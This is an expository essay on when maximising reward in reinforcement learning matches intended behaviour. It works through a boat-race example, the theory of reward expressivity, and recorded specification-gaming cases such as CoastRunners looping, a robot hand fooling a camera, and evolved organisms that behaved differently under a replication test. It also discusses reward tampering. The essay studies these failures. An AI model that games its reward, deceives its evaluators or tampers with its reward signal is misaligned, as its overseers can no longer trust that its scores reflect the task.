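# When Maximising Reward Produces Intuitively Optimal Behaviour, and When It Does Not

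## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. The designer decides what earns reward or trains a second model to score the agent's behaviour. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Much of its appeal is that the designer can state a goal without knowing how to reach it.

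Researchers call a policy "optimal" when it maximises expected reward. In ordinary speech, the optimal way to race a boat is the way a good judge of boat racing would pick. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that these two meanings agree, and many agents have earned record scores through a bug or a loophole. Even so, it is natural to expect an agent that collects the most reward possible to be doing the task as well as possible, and the technical definition makes this look almost true by definition. The question is when the two meanings do agree.

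### Reward, return and the optimal policy

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. The probabilities of moving to each new state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For a boat in a race, that includes its position, its speed, and which targets have reappeared since the boat last hit them.

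A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A policy that never randomises is deterministic. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually weighted less. A reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value and a reward 100 steps away about 37%. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. Because chance affects each run, theorists compare policies by expected return, the average return over all the runs that a policy might produce.

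Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write expected return in a form that makes the rest of the subject easier to follow. Pick one state and one action. Whenever the policy takes that action in that state, at step t, add γ^t to a tally. The average of the tally over runs is the visit count of that pair: how often, discounted and on average, the policy takes that action in that state. Every reward the agent earns belongs to some such pair, so one can group the terms of the return by pair instead of by time. This gives

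J(policy) = the sum, over all states and actions, of reward(state, action) × visit count(state, action).

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Several policies may be optimal. The policy affects J only by changing the visit counts, and the designer's choice of rewards affects J only by changing the numbers that multiply those counts.

Every policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A policy can change only how that total is distributed. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), rescale the counts to sum to one, which makes no substantive difference.

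*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this geometrically. With finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that policies can achieve fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner comes from a deterministic policy. Expected return is linear across the solid, meaning it rises at a constant rate in one direction, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, and sometimes along a whole edge or face as well. One can therefore find the best visit counts by linear programming and then calculate the policy from them. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is done by dividing the count of each action in a state by the total for that state.

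The corners matter more than the algorithm here, because some deterministic policy is optimal whatever rewards the designer picks. Maximising expected return does not favour compromise between two ways of behaving. If one gives a higher expected return than the other, the best choice is to use only that one.

### A boat race in numbers

Suppose a boat starts next to a small loop of targets. It can head straight for the finish line, which it reaches at step 20. Crossing the line earns 100 points and ends the race, after which the boat earns nothing more. Alternatively, it can circle the loop forever. Each lap takes 5 steps and hits a target worth 10 points, which reappears in time for the next lap. The discount factor is 0.99.

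Finishing is worth 100 × 0.99^20, or about 82. In terms of visit counts, crossing the line has a count of 0.82 and a reward of 100.

Circling pays 10 points at steps 5, 10, 15 and so on. Each payment counts for 0.99^5, or about 0.951, times the one before, so the return is a geometric series:

10 × (0.951 + 0.951² + 0.951³ + …) = 10 × 0.951 / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 194.

Here hitting a target has a visit count of about 19.4 and a reward of 10. The circling boat's return has passed the finisher's total return by the time it hits its eleventh target, at step 55.

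Mixing the two earns less than circling for ever. A boat that tosses a fair coin before each lap, to decide between another lap and the finish line, earns about 87. Any plan to circle for a while and then finish also earns between 82 and 194. Circling for ever is therefore technically the optimal policy for this reward function, though it is not what people would ordinarily call good racing. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner. The race is invented, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar real experiment.

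The designer could fix this race by raising the prize above about 237 points or by no longer awarding points for targets. Both fixes are easy to see after watching the boat circle, but harder to see beforehand because points for targets look like harmless encouragement.

### The inference in five premises

To say what went wrong, one needs a name for the standard that circling fails. Intuitively optimal behaviour is the behaviour that the designer, fully informed of what the agent does and of its effects, would judge best for the task. A true reward is a reward function that ranks policies as that judgement does, where one exists. The proxy reward is the function that the agent actually receives or learns. The step from "this agent maximises reward" to "this agent behaves optimally", in the everyday sense, then rests on five premises:

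1. Some reward function ranks policies as the designer's informed judgement does.
2. The policy with the highest expected return, under the chosen horizon and beliefs, is the one that this judgement calls best.
3. The reward function actually in use agrees with that true reward, exactly or closely enough.
4. The signal that reaches the agent stays faithful to the reward function whatever the agent does.
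5. The trained agent really maximises that signal, outside training as well as during it.

In the boat race, the third premise fails and the others hold. Suppose the designer ranks finishing first, staying at the dock second and circling last, because a circling boat gets in everyone's way. A reward of 100 at the finish line and −1 for each lap produces that order, with returns of about 82, 0 and −19. So a suitable reward function exists, and its best policy is the one the designer wants, but the designer wrote a different reward function.

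The second premise looks redundant beside the first until one notices that a table of rewards ranks nothing on its own. It does so only together with a discount factor and a set of beliefs about how the world responds to actions. The original race, with its 100 points for finishing and 10 per target, shows how much can hang on the discount factor alone:

| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Optimal policy |
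|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 194.0 | circling |
| 0.95 | 35.8 | 34.2 | finishing |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 14.4 | circling |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the endless supply of targets is worth more than the prize. The targets are also worth more at 0.90, because the first ones come sooner and the prize is too far off to count for much. Finishing is worth more only between roughly 0.925 and 0.96, so a designer who tested the boat at 0.95 might conclude that the rewards were fine. An agent can also behave badly because of a false belief. If its model of the course wrongly includes a wall across the channel, it would stay at the dock even under the true reward.

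The fourth premise concerns the machinery that delivers the reward. If the boat's controller could reach the scoring computer and credit itself with 10 points at every step, that would be worth 990, far more than racing or circling. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces or reports the reward instead of doing the task. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, their term for when pursuing a proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. They concede that the distinction is unclear, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. Designing such a function would move the problem from the fourth premise to the third. The two premises still seem worth separating, because checking that a rule is the right one and protecting the device that applies it are different jobs.

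The fifth premise is about the agent that training produces. An optimal policy can exist without any training run finding it, and a policy that earned the most reward on the training course may not do so on a new one. An agent can still behave well when this premise is false. A boat that never stumbled on the loop during training will finish the race, collect its 82, and look like a success. The five premises are therefore jointly sufficient for good behaviour, but they need not all be true for an agent to behave well. Better training can also make behaviour worse, if it leads the agent to find a loop it would have missed with weaker training. Skalse and colleagues remark that improved optimisation often brings unexpected, qualitative changes in what an agent does, and they give this as a reason for not assuming anything about how close to optimal a trained policy will be.

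### Two strengths of agreement

The third premise asks for agreement between two reward functions, and agreement can be strong or weak.

In the strong form, both functions rank all policies in the same order, including ties. Skalse and colleagues call such functions equivalent, and they call a pair of functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. They consider the whole ordering because a learning algorithm passes through a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with a higher proxy return. If the orderings match, every move to a higher proxy return also raises the true return, wherever training stops.

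The weak form requires only that the two functions have the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a reward function used to compute an optimal policy needs only to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Many functions may qualify. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how to infer rewards from behaviour, starting from the fact that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy.

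For the inference to hold, even the weak form must require that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true reward. Sharing one optimal policy is not enough. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it shares an optimal policy with any other reward function, but it gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

The boat race shows the difference between the two forms. If the designer keeps the 10 points per target and raises the prize for finishing to 300, finishing is worth about 245, circling 194 and staying at the dock 0. The designer's own order was finishing, dock, circling, so the proxy and true reward both rank finishing first but order the other two differently. This difference has no effect as long as the boat can finish and training teaches it to. But if its engine is too weak for the open channel, or training ends before it has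 learned the full course, the proxy still rewards circling more than staying at the dock, whereas the designer would choose the dock.

The amount of agreement the third premise needs therefore depends on the fifth. Agreement about the best policy is enough if the agent is certain to reach the exact optimum and the optimum stays within its reach after training. That certainty is rare in real training, so the ranking of the next-best policies usually matters too.

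## What counts as intuitively optimal behaviour, tested on recorded exploits

All five premises depend on the phrase "intuitively optimal", which is loose enough that someone could call every high-scoring policy optimal or every surprising one a failure. Real cases are a good check on the definition, because researchers have recorded dozens of agents that scored well in ways nobody expected, and people agree about whether most of the results were good.

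### Three readings of the phrase

"Intuitively optimal" could mean whatever behaviour the designer had in mind before training. This prior-intention reading is easy to apply, because the designer can write the plan down in advance, but it treats every improvement on the plan as a fault.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by copying, mutating and selecting them. A score called the fitness function determines which ones survive, so it plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. In one account, Laura Grabowski and colleagues bred digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, rewarding progress along it and penalising steps off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best possible organism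 to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty. But one run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. It would be odd to call overshooting optimal just because the researchers had expected it.

On a second reading, intuitively optimal behaviour is what a competent observer would call best. This standard doesn't depend on the designer's imagination, but observers can judge only what they see. Babak Hodjat, another contributor to the collection, evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that selectively forwards an input signal. Some of the solutions seemed to have too few rules to do the job, and the experimenters suspected an exploit. A competent observer would have rejected these solutions, but when the experimenters tested every possible case, the output was always right. The rules worked because they relied on the order in which the software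 evaluated them.

The third reading, informed endorsement, is the definition this report has already adopted. Behaviour is intuitively optimal if the designer, fully informed, would judge it best for the task. This definition allows for good behaviour the designer didn't expect, and it doesn't treat how behaviour looks as final.

Informed endorsement also has problems. Nobody is ever fully informed, so we have to estimate what fully informed designers would endorse from what the actual designers did as they learned more. Designers can also disagree, or realise from the result that they had never quite decided what they wanted. But these problems arise in cases that are hard to judge by any standard, while relying on prior intention or expert opinion leads to confident mistakes in easy cases.

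### Loopholes in the rules

In the plainest exploits the software works exactly as written, and the reward pays for something other than the task.

The boat in the earlier calculation has a real counterpart in CoastRunners, a video game that most people understand to be about finishing a boat race quickly and preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

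The comparison with human players is weaker evidence than it seems, because people trying to win a race may not be trying to collect points. More importantly, OpenAI reports that the loop scored higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. If so, further training on the same score could not have brought the boat back to racing, even though OpenAI never showed that the lagoon loop was the best possible policy.

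*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind discussion of such cases, describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which makes a task easier to learn by rewarding intermediate steps. According to OpenAI, the points came with the game. OpenAI therefore borrowed a reward function rather than writing a bad one, and its makers had never meant it to represent the whole purpose of the game.

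The same kind of fault appeared in a physical robot in 2004. The designers of a small Lego Mindstorms robot wanted it to follow a marked path, so they rewarded it for staying on the path. The robot could go forward, left or right, and they expected it to drive forward and turn at the bends. Instead, it alternated two combinations of these moves to zigzag backwards, and collected its reward by travelling repeatedly over the first straight stretch. A reward based on position would have closed the loophole, but the robot's sensors were too limited for that, so the designers added a reward for forward movement. The case appears to come from Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, who ran a standard learning algorithm on board such a robot and compared two tasks.

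Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he looked at the creatures, he found long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air as they fell.

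The Lego block case is the most quoted of the loopholes, and it is more complicated than the retellings suggest. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so a reward for stacking alone gave the arm nothing to learn from. The team therefore added rewards for the intermediate steps. In the published scheme, the arm receives 0.125 at each time step if its fingers are at the brick, 0.25 if the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks are stacked. The team notes in its table of rewards that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. In one version, though, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face.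 The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face and earned the grasping reward without grasping the brick.

Flipping may not have been the optimal policy for that faulty reward. Popov and colleagues mention the flip as one of several failures they met while designing the reward, but they don't give that version's reward values. If these were close to the published ones, an arm that received the grasping reward on all 150 steps of an episode would have earned 37.5, while the arms that stacked reliably earned over 100. On those figures, the arm had settled on a small reward that was easy to find, and a better optimiser would have gone on to stack the bricks.

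In a similar failure on the team's list, some arms grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. Unlike the boat, then, the Lego arm may have been optimised too weakly, in addition to having the wrong reward.

### Bugs in the simulator

Other agents have earned their scores by exploiting errors in the software that simulates their environment. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games. This method makes hundreds of random variations of a network, has each one play the game, and moves the network towards the variations that scored best. The reward was the game score.

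In the game Q\*bert, the player jumps from platform to platform to complete each level. One of the networks completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For a reason the researchers could not identify, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the network gained close to a million points before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000.

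The network managed this only some of the time, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their opening conditions. Its average was still about 263,000, compared with about 16,700 and 5,100 for the networks from the other two training runs, so it was by far the best of the three by expected return. But someone who watched a single game would most likely have seen a mediocre player and no exploit.

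In a second trick from the same experiments, the player repeatedly jumped off the platform with an enemy close behind, and the enemy followed and died. Accounts differ on whether this was a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one, which would make it a loophole in the scoring rules. Lehman and colleagues, who count Chrabaszcz among their co-authors, call it a known bug in which the game doesn't register the lost life. It can be hard to tell a bug from a loophole, but the designer's verdict on the behaviour doesn't depend on which it was.

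Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment with aircraft brakes is a clearer case of bad behaviour earning a high score. He tried to evolve software to control the cable that stops a plane as it lands on an aircraft carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. He expected a long search, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the program could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore scored about the worst possible landing as a perfectly gentle stop.

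Exploits of simulator bugs are also relevant to agents outside simulators, according to Krakovna and colleagues. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the setting, and that designers make such assumptions about real systems too, often without noticing. In their hypothetical example, the designer of a program that manages traffic assumes that the routing infrastructure has no software faults or security holes. The evolved circuit described below is a real case, in which an optimiser used features of a physical laboratory that the experimenters had not taken into account.

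### Deceived sensors

In a third group of cases, the rule and the setting may both be sound, but the reward depends on a measurement that the agent's behaviour makes inaccurate.

The best-known example comes from a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged the hand's behaviour through a camera, and the output of a model trained on their judgements served as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

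Either of two premises could be at fault here. If the reward function is "whatever the evaluators approve of", it is the wrong function. If it is "the object is in the hand", the function is right but the reward signal is inaccurate. The case falls just short of reward tampering, because the hand did nothing to the camera or the evaluators. It also shows a problem with using expert opinion as the standard, since the observers in this experiment approved of the behaviour.

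Instruments can fail in the same way as people. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Networks of transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell gave credit for the strength of any output, even pure noise, to get the search started. The rest of the score rose as the frequency got closer to the target and became steadier.

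Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to score well. This happened partly because the reward gave high scores to amplified noise, and partly because the measurement could not distinguish a signal the circuit had made from one it had received.

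Bird and Layzell were delighted with these circuits. They wanted to know how organisms acquire new senses, and they present the radio as only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution. But it was useless as an oscillator. Informed endorsement therefore has to concern what is best *for the task*. Otherwise, any failure that taught its designer something would count as a success.

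Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms at high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always presented the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed each test and replicated faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

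These cases are good evidence that the failure takes many forms, but poor evidence of how often it occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and published 32 of the 90 they received. People have more reason to write up a somersaulting pole than an agent that worked as intended. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an exploit that defeats the measurement the designer relies on tends to go unnoticed.

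### Ingenuity and exploits

Some surprises please everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, now famous as move 37, that astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Like all the behaviours above, it was nobody's plan. Prior intention would therefore reject the good surprises along with the bad ones. The other two readings do separate the cases, though they draw the line in different places:

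| Behaviour | A competent observer, at first sight | The designer, fully informed |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | rejects it | rejects it |
| Hand hovering in front of the camera | accepts it | rejects it |
| Circuit amplifying radio signals | accepts it on the score | rejects it as an oscillator |
| Multiplexer with too few rules | suspects an exploit | accepts it |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | is taken by surprise | accepts it |

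It is hard to say what distinguishes the behaviours that the informed designer accepts. Krakovna and colleagues put unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and move 37 at the other. They argue that the same inventiveness produces both, and that the result is welcome when the designer has specified the task correctly. They also concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. They seem right, because every obvious test fails in some cases.

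One possible way to tell an exploit from an ingenious solution is whether it gets around a restriction or respects it. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could cope with broken legs. They asked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, including one they thought impossible, in which no foot touches the ground. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that the arm would have to push a small box around. The arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, then held the box firmly.

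Lehman and colleagues class the elbow-walking as a legitimate solution but the gripper's behaviour as an exploited bug, because it undermined the experimenters' intent. Yet both machines did a job despite missing an ability. A factory manager with a jammed gripper would welcome the gripper's workaround, and the owner of a six-legged robot with a camera on its back might well reject the elbow-walking.

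Robustness is a more promising test, since exploits often depend on accidents of their setting, as the radio circuits depended on nearby computers. By contrast, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots that reached a light by spinning towards it in loops. The spinning looked wasteful compared with the smooth steering they had expected, but it coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. An observer who rejected the spinning because of how it looked would therefore have been wrong, and testing its robustness would have revealed the mistake.

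It misclassifies other cases, though. The boat's loop is an exploit, but it works for as long as the game keeps replacing its targets. In the Atari game Breakout, Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw one network open a hole at the side of the wall of bricks and send the ball through it. This is an admired tactic that reinforcement-learning agents also find, but the network quickly lost when the opening conditions changed.

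The best sign of whether a behaviour is intuitively optimal may be what the designer changes after learning how it works. Krcah changed his score, Ofria changed his test, and the physicists in another anecdote patched their model after a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed all the atoms at a single point. Hodjat's team kept the score and gave up its belief that the job needed more rules. This sign comes too late to prevent an exploit, and it depends on someone looking closely enough to see how the behaviour works.

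One behaviour can be an exploit for one person and a success for another, even when neither is misinformed. Krakovna and colleagues observe that researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know which algorithm can reach the highest score. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole, and finding one is a good sign. Chrabaszcz and colleagues accordingly list discovering the Q\*bert bug among their paper's contributions. Someone who wanted a program that plays Q\*bert as a game would reject the same network, because that is a different task. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games in the shortest time, often have separate record categories, one that permits glitches and another that bans them.

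If this is right, whether a behaviour is ingenious or an exploit depends on how it relates to the agent's purpose. Anyone checking for exploits therefore needs to know what the agent is for, because they cannot tell the two apart by inspecting the behaviour alone.

### The objection that the agent did nothing wrong

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, objects to the negative connotations of words like "hack" and "exploit". An agent told only to maximise reward is allowed to get it however it can, and she calls the behaviour "completely permissible and encouraged given the requirement to maximize". It looks bad only when judged by outside values, such as the designer's wishes. Roff compares this to an old difficulty for utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham held that the game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. By that rule, a man who prefers push-pin to looking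 after his children does nothing wrong, and people who criticise him are judging him by some further goal.

Roff is right about the agent. The boat didn't malfunction, and Krakovna and colleagues likewise blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. But Roff's point doesn't support the inference from "maximises reward" to "behaves optimally" in the sense most people care about. People who want a race run or a brick stacked find that inference reassuring because they take "optimally" to refer to what they want. If the word means only "with the highest score", the inference holds, but they can't learn from it whether the agent will do what they want.

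The outside values are also more closely connected to the reward than the objection implies. In the recorded cases, the designers chose a reward as a means to something else, based on factual beliefs. OpenAI believed that an agent with a high score in CoastRunners would also finish the race. Popov's team believed that a raised brick must be held. Feldt's simulator was built on the assumption that a calculated force of zero meant a gentle stop. All three beliefs were false, and one can show this without having an opinion on whether boat races are worthwhile.

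Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a related argument with an imaginary kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. He is replying to reinforcement-learning researchers who proposed that such a reward would lead a robot to develop perception, language and even social skills to keep a kitchen clean. Glukhov answers that it could equally lead the robot to destroy every source of mess, including the pets and the family. He allows that a designer could write constraints into the reward, but somebody would still have to know what to forbid, and that knowledge comes from outside the robot's task. The thought experiment explains why maximising the reward can't settle whether an agent did well, though it doesn't show how often real agents go wrong.

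Roff's argument limits what informed endorsement can establish. She imagines a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people, and she thinks a good agent ought not to plan his outings for him. If he built an agent that did, and he knew and approved of everything it did, its behaviour would be intuitively optimal in the sense used here, because the standard measures success at the designer's task, not whether the task is decent.

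## Whether a reward function can express what is wanted

The first premise is that some reward function ranks policies the same way the designer's informed judgement does. This was true in the boat race, but whether it is true in general depends on how much of that judgement the reward function has to reproduce.

### Rewarding a policy the designer already knows

A reward function can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving the agent 1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes for the current state, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, for a total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. No policy can receive more, and any policy that departs from the prescription in a state it actually reaches receives less. The chosen policy is therefore the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in states the agent never reaches.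 Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accordingly call the question of whether a reward function can express a task "rather trivial" if expressing a task only means making one deterministic policy optimal.

This result helps very little in practice, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, and someone who knew that could program the boat directly. The method also assumes the prior-intention reading of "optimal". If AlphaGo's designers had been able to reward it this way, move 37 would have lost it a point unless they had thought of the move themselves. The reward also ranks imperfect behaviour poorly, because a single departure from the prescribed course loses the boat the same amount whether it drifts a metre wide or rams a swimmer, provided it then returns to the policy.

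The method also fails for some policies that randomise. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some reward only if there is a list of allowed actions for each state and the set consists of all the policies that keep to the lists. No reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would also be optimal.

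### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true.

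"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite records of what an agent observed and did. It uses lotteries because chance usually affects what happens. One policy is better than another if, from some length of history onwards, its lottery is always the preferred one. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. This result allows the discount factor to vary with the latest observation and action too.

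Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Being indifferent is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a penny, but someone who can't weigh happiness against justice still can't when one side improves slightly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses happiness and justice as an example of values that may be impossible to compare, and points out that writing down a reward rules this possibility out.

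Transitivity forbids preferences that run in a circle. A careful designer may never have such preferences, but a committee easily can. Suppose a committee is comparing a fast design, a safe one and a cheap one. The engineer ranks them fast, safe, cheap; the captain ranks them safe, cheap, fast; and the accountant ranks them cheap, fast, safe. By majority vote, fast beats safe, safe beats cheap, and cheap beats fast, so no assignment of numbers to the designs can reproduce the committee's preferences.

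Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. Limits on averages break this rule. Suppose a courier firm wants a van to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most one parking fine a week. A careful plan delivers 50 parcels a week with one fine, and a hurried plan delivers 80 with two, so the firm prefers the careful plan. Now let a fair coin decide each week whether the van goes out at all. The careful plan then averages 25 parcels and half a fine, while the hurried plan averages 40 parcels and one fine. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the hurried plan. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

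Under the continuity axiom, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are a parcel delivered on time, a parcel delivered late, and a pedestrian killed. A designer who puts safety strictly first would prefer the late parcel to any gamble between the other two, however small the chance of a death, and so violates the axiom. Few people really hold this view, since every trip carries some risk of killing a pedestrian and the view would therefore rule out driving the van at all.

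The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows an earlier step to shrink the difference in value between two continuations, by a factor between 0 and 1, but not to reverse their order. Someone who wants rice for dinner if they had pasta for lunch, but pasta if they had rice, violates it.

The first four axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each whole history can be given a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The change in the utility of the history so far can then serve as a sort of reward at each step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do it. The fifth axiom removes the need for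 this record.

So the first premise is true for a designer whose judgement satisfies all five, and the theorem comes with an efficient procedure for building the reward from the preferences. The preferences also fix the discount factor, so on this account it is part of the goal, although in the boat race it looked like a setting the designer could choose freely.

Designers' judgements may not always satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people's choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This seems right about careless choices, but it doesn't cover the courier firm, which has thought about its limit on fines and means it. One could argue that the firm should put a price on each fine instead, but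 that would require it to change its goal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from the desired behaviour and ask which tasks a Markov reward can express in environments with finitely many states. They consider three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than every other policy. The second is an ordering of policies, which could rank excellent policies above good ones and good ones above those to avoid. The third is an ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length, which can express instructions such as "get to the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least to the halfway point within twenty". For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

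A small case shows why. Suppose a car alternates for ever between two roads, and a coin decides which comes first. On each road it can keep left or keep right. The designer doesn't mind which side the car uses, as long as it is the same on both roads. With a discount factor of 0.99, each road has a total visit count of 50 whatever the car does. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards for keeping left and right on the first road, and L₂ and R₂ for those on the second. The four deterministic policies then have these returns:

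| First road | Second road | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 50 × (L₁ + L₂) |
| right | right | 50 × (R₁ + R₂) |
| left | right | 50 × (L₁ + R₂) |
| right | left | 50 × (R₁ + L₂) |

The returns of the two matching policies add up to 50 × (L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂), and so do the returns of the two mixed ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both matching policies score higher than both mixed ones, because their total would then have to be larger. A different discount factor would only replace the 50 with another number. A Markov reward scores the car's action on each road separately, while the designer cares about how the two actions relate. For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

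The designer can still make an acceptable policy optimal by rewarding only one side. A reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right gives returns of 100 for keeping left on both roads, 50 for each mixed policy, and 0 for keeping right on both. But the two mixed policies, which cause collisions, then rank above keeping right on both roads, which the designer likes just as much as keeping left on both. If training stops early, it could therefore have moved the car from a safe policy to a dangerous one.

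Abel and colleagues also give a less troubling counterexample, in which the designer accepts only one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can distinguish the two policies, but Bowling and colleagues argue that no meaningful goal does either, because the policies produce identical histories. They attribute the matching problem, by contrast, to a violation of the fifth axiom.

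For a given environment and task, an algorithm can find a suitable reward or prove that there is none. It first calculates each policy's visit counts, which makes the requirement that one policy beat another a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can then find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

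For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. A series that starts outside the acceptable set must include a neighbour before it reaches the set, so if every acceptable policy beats every neighbour, it also beats every other unacceptable policy.

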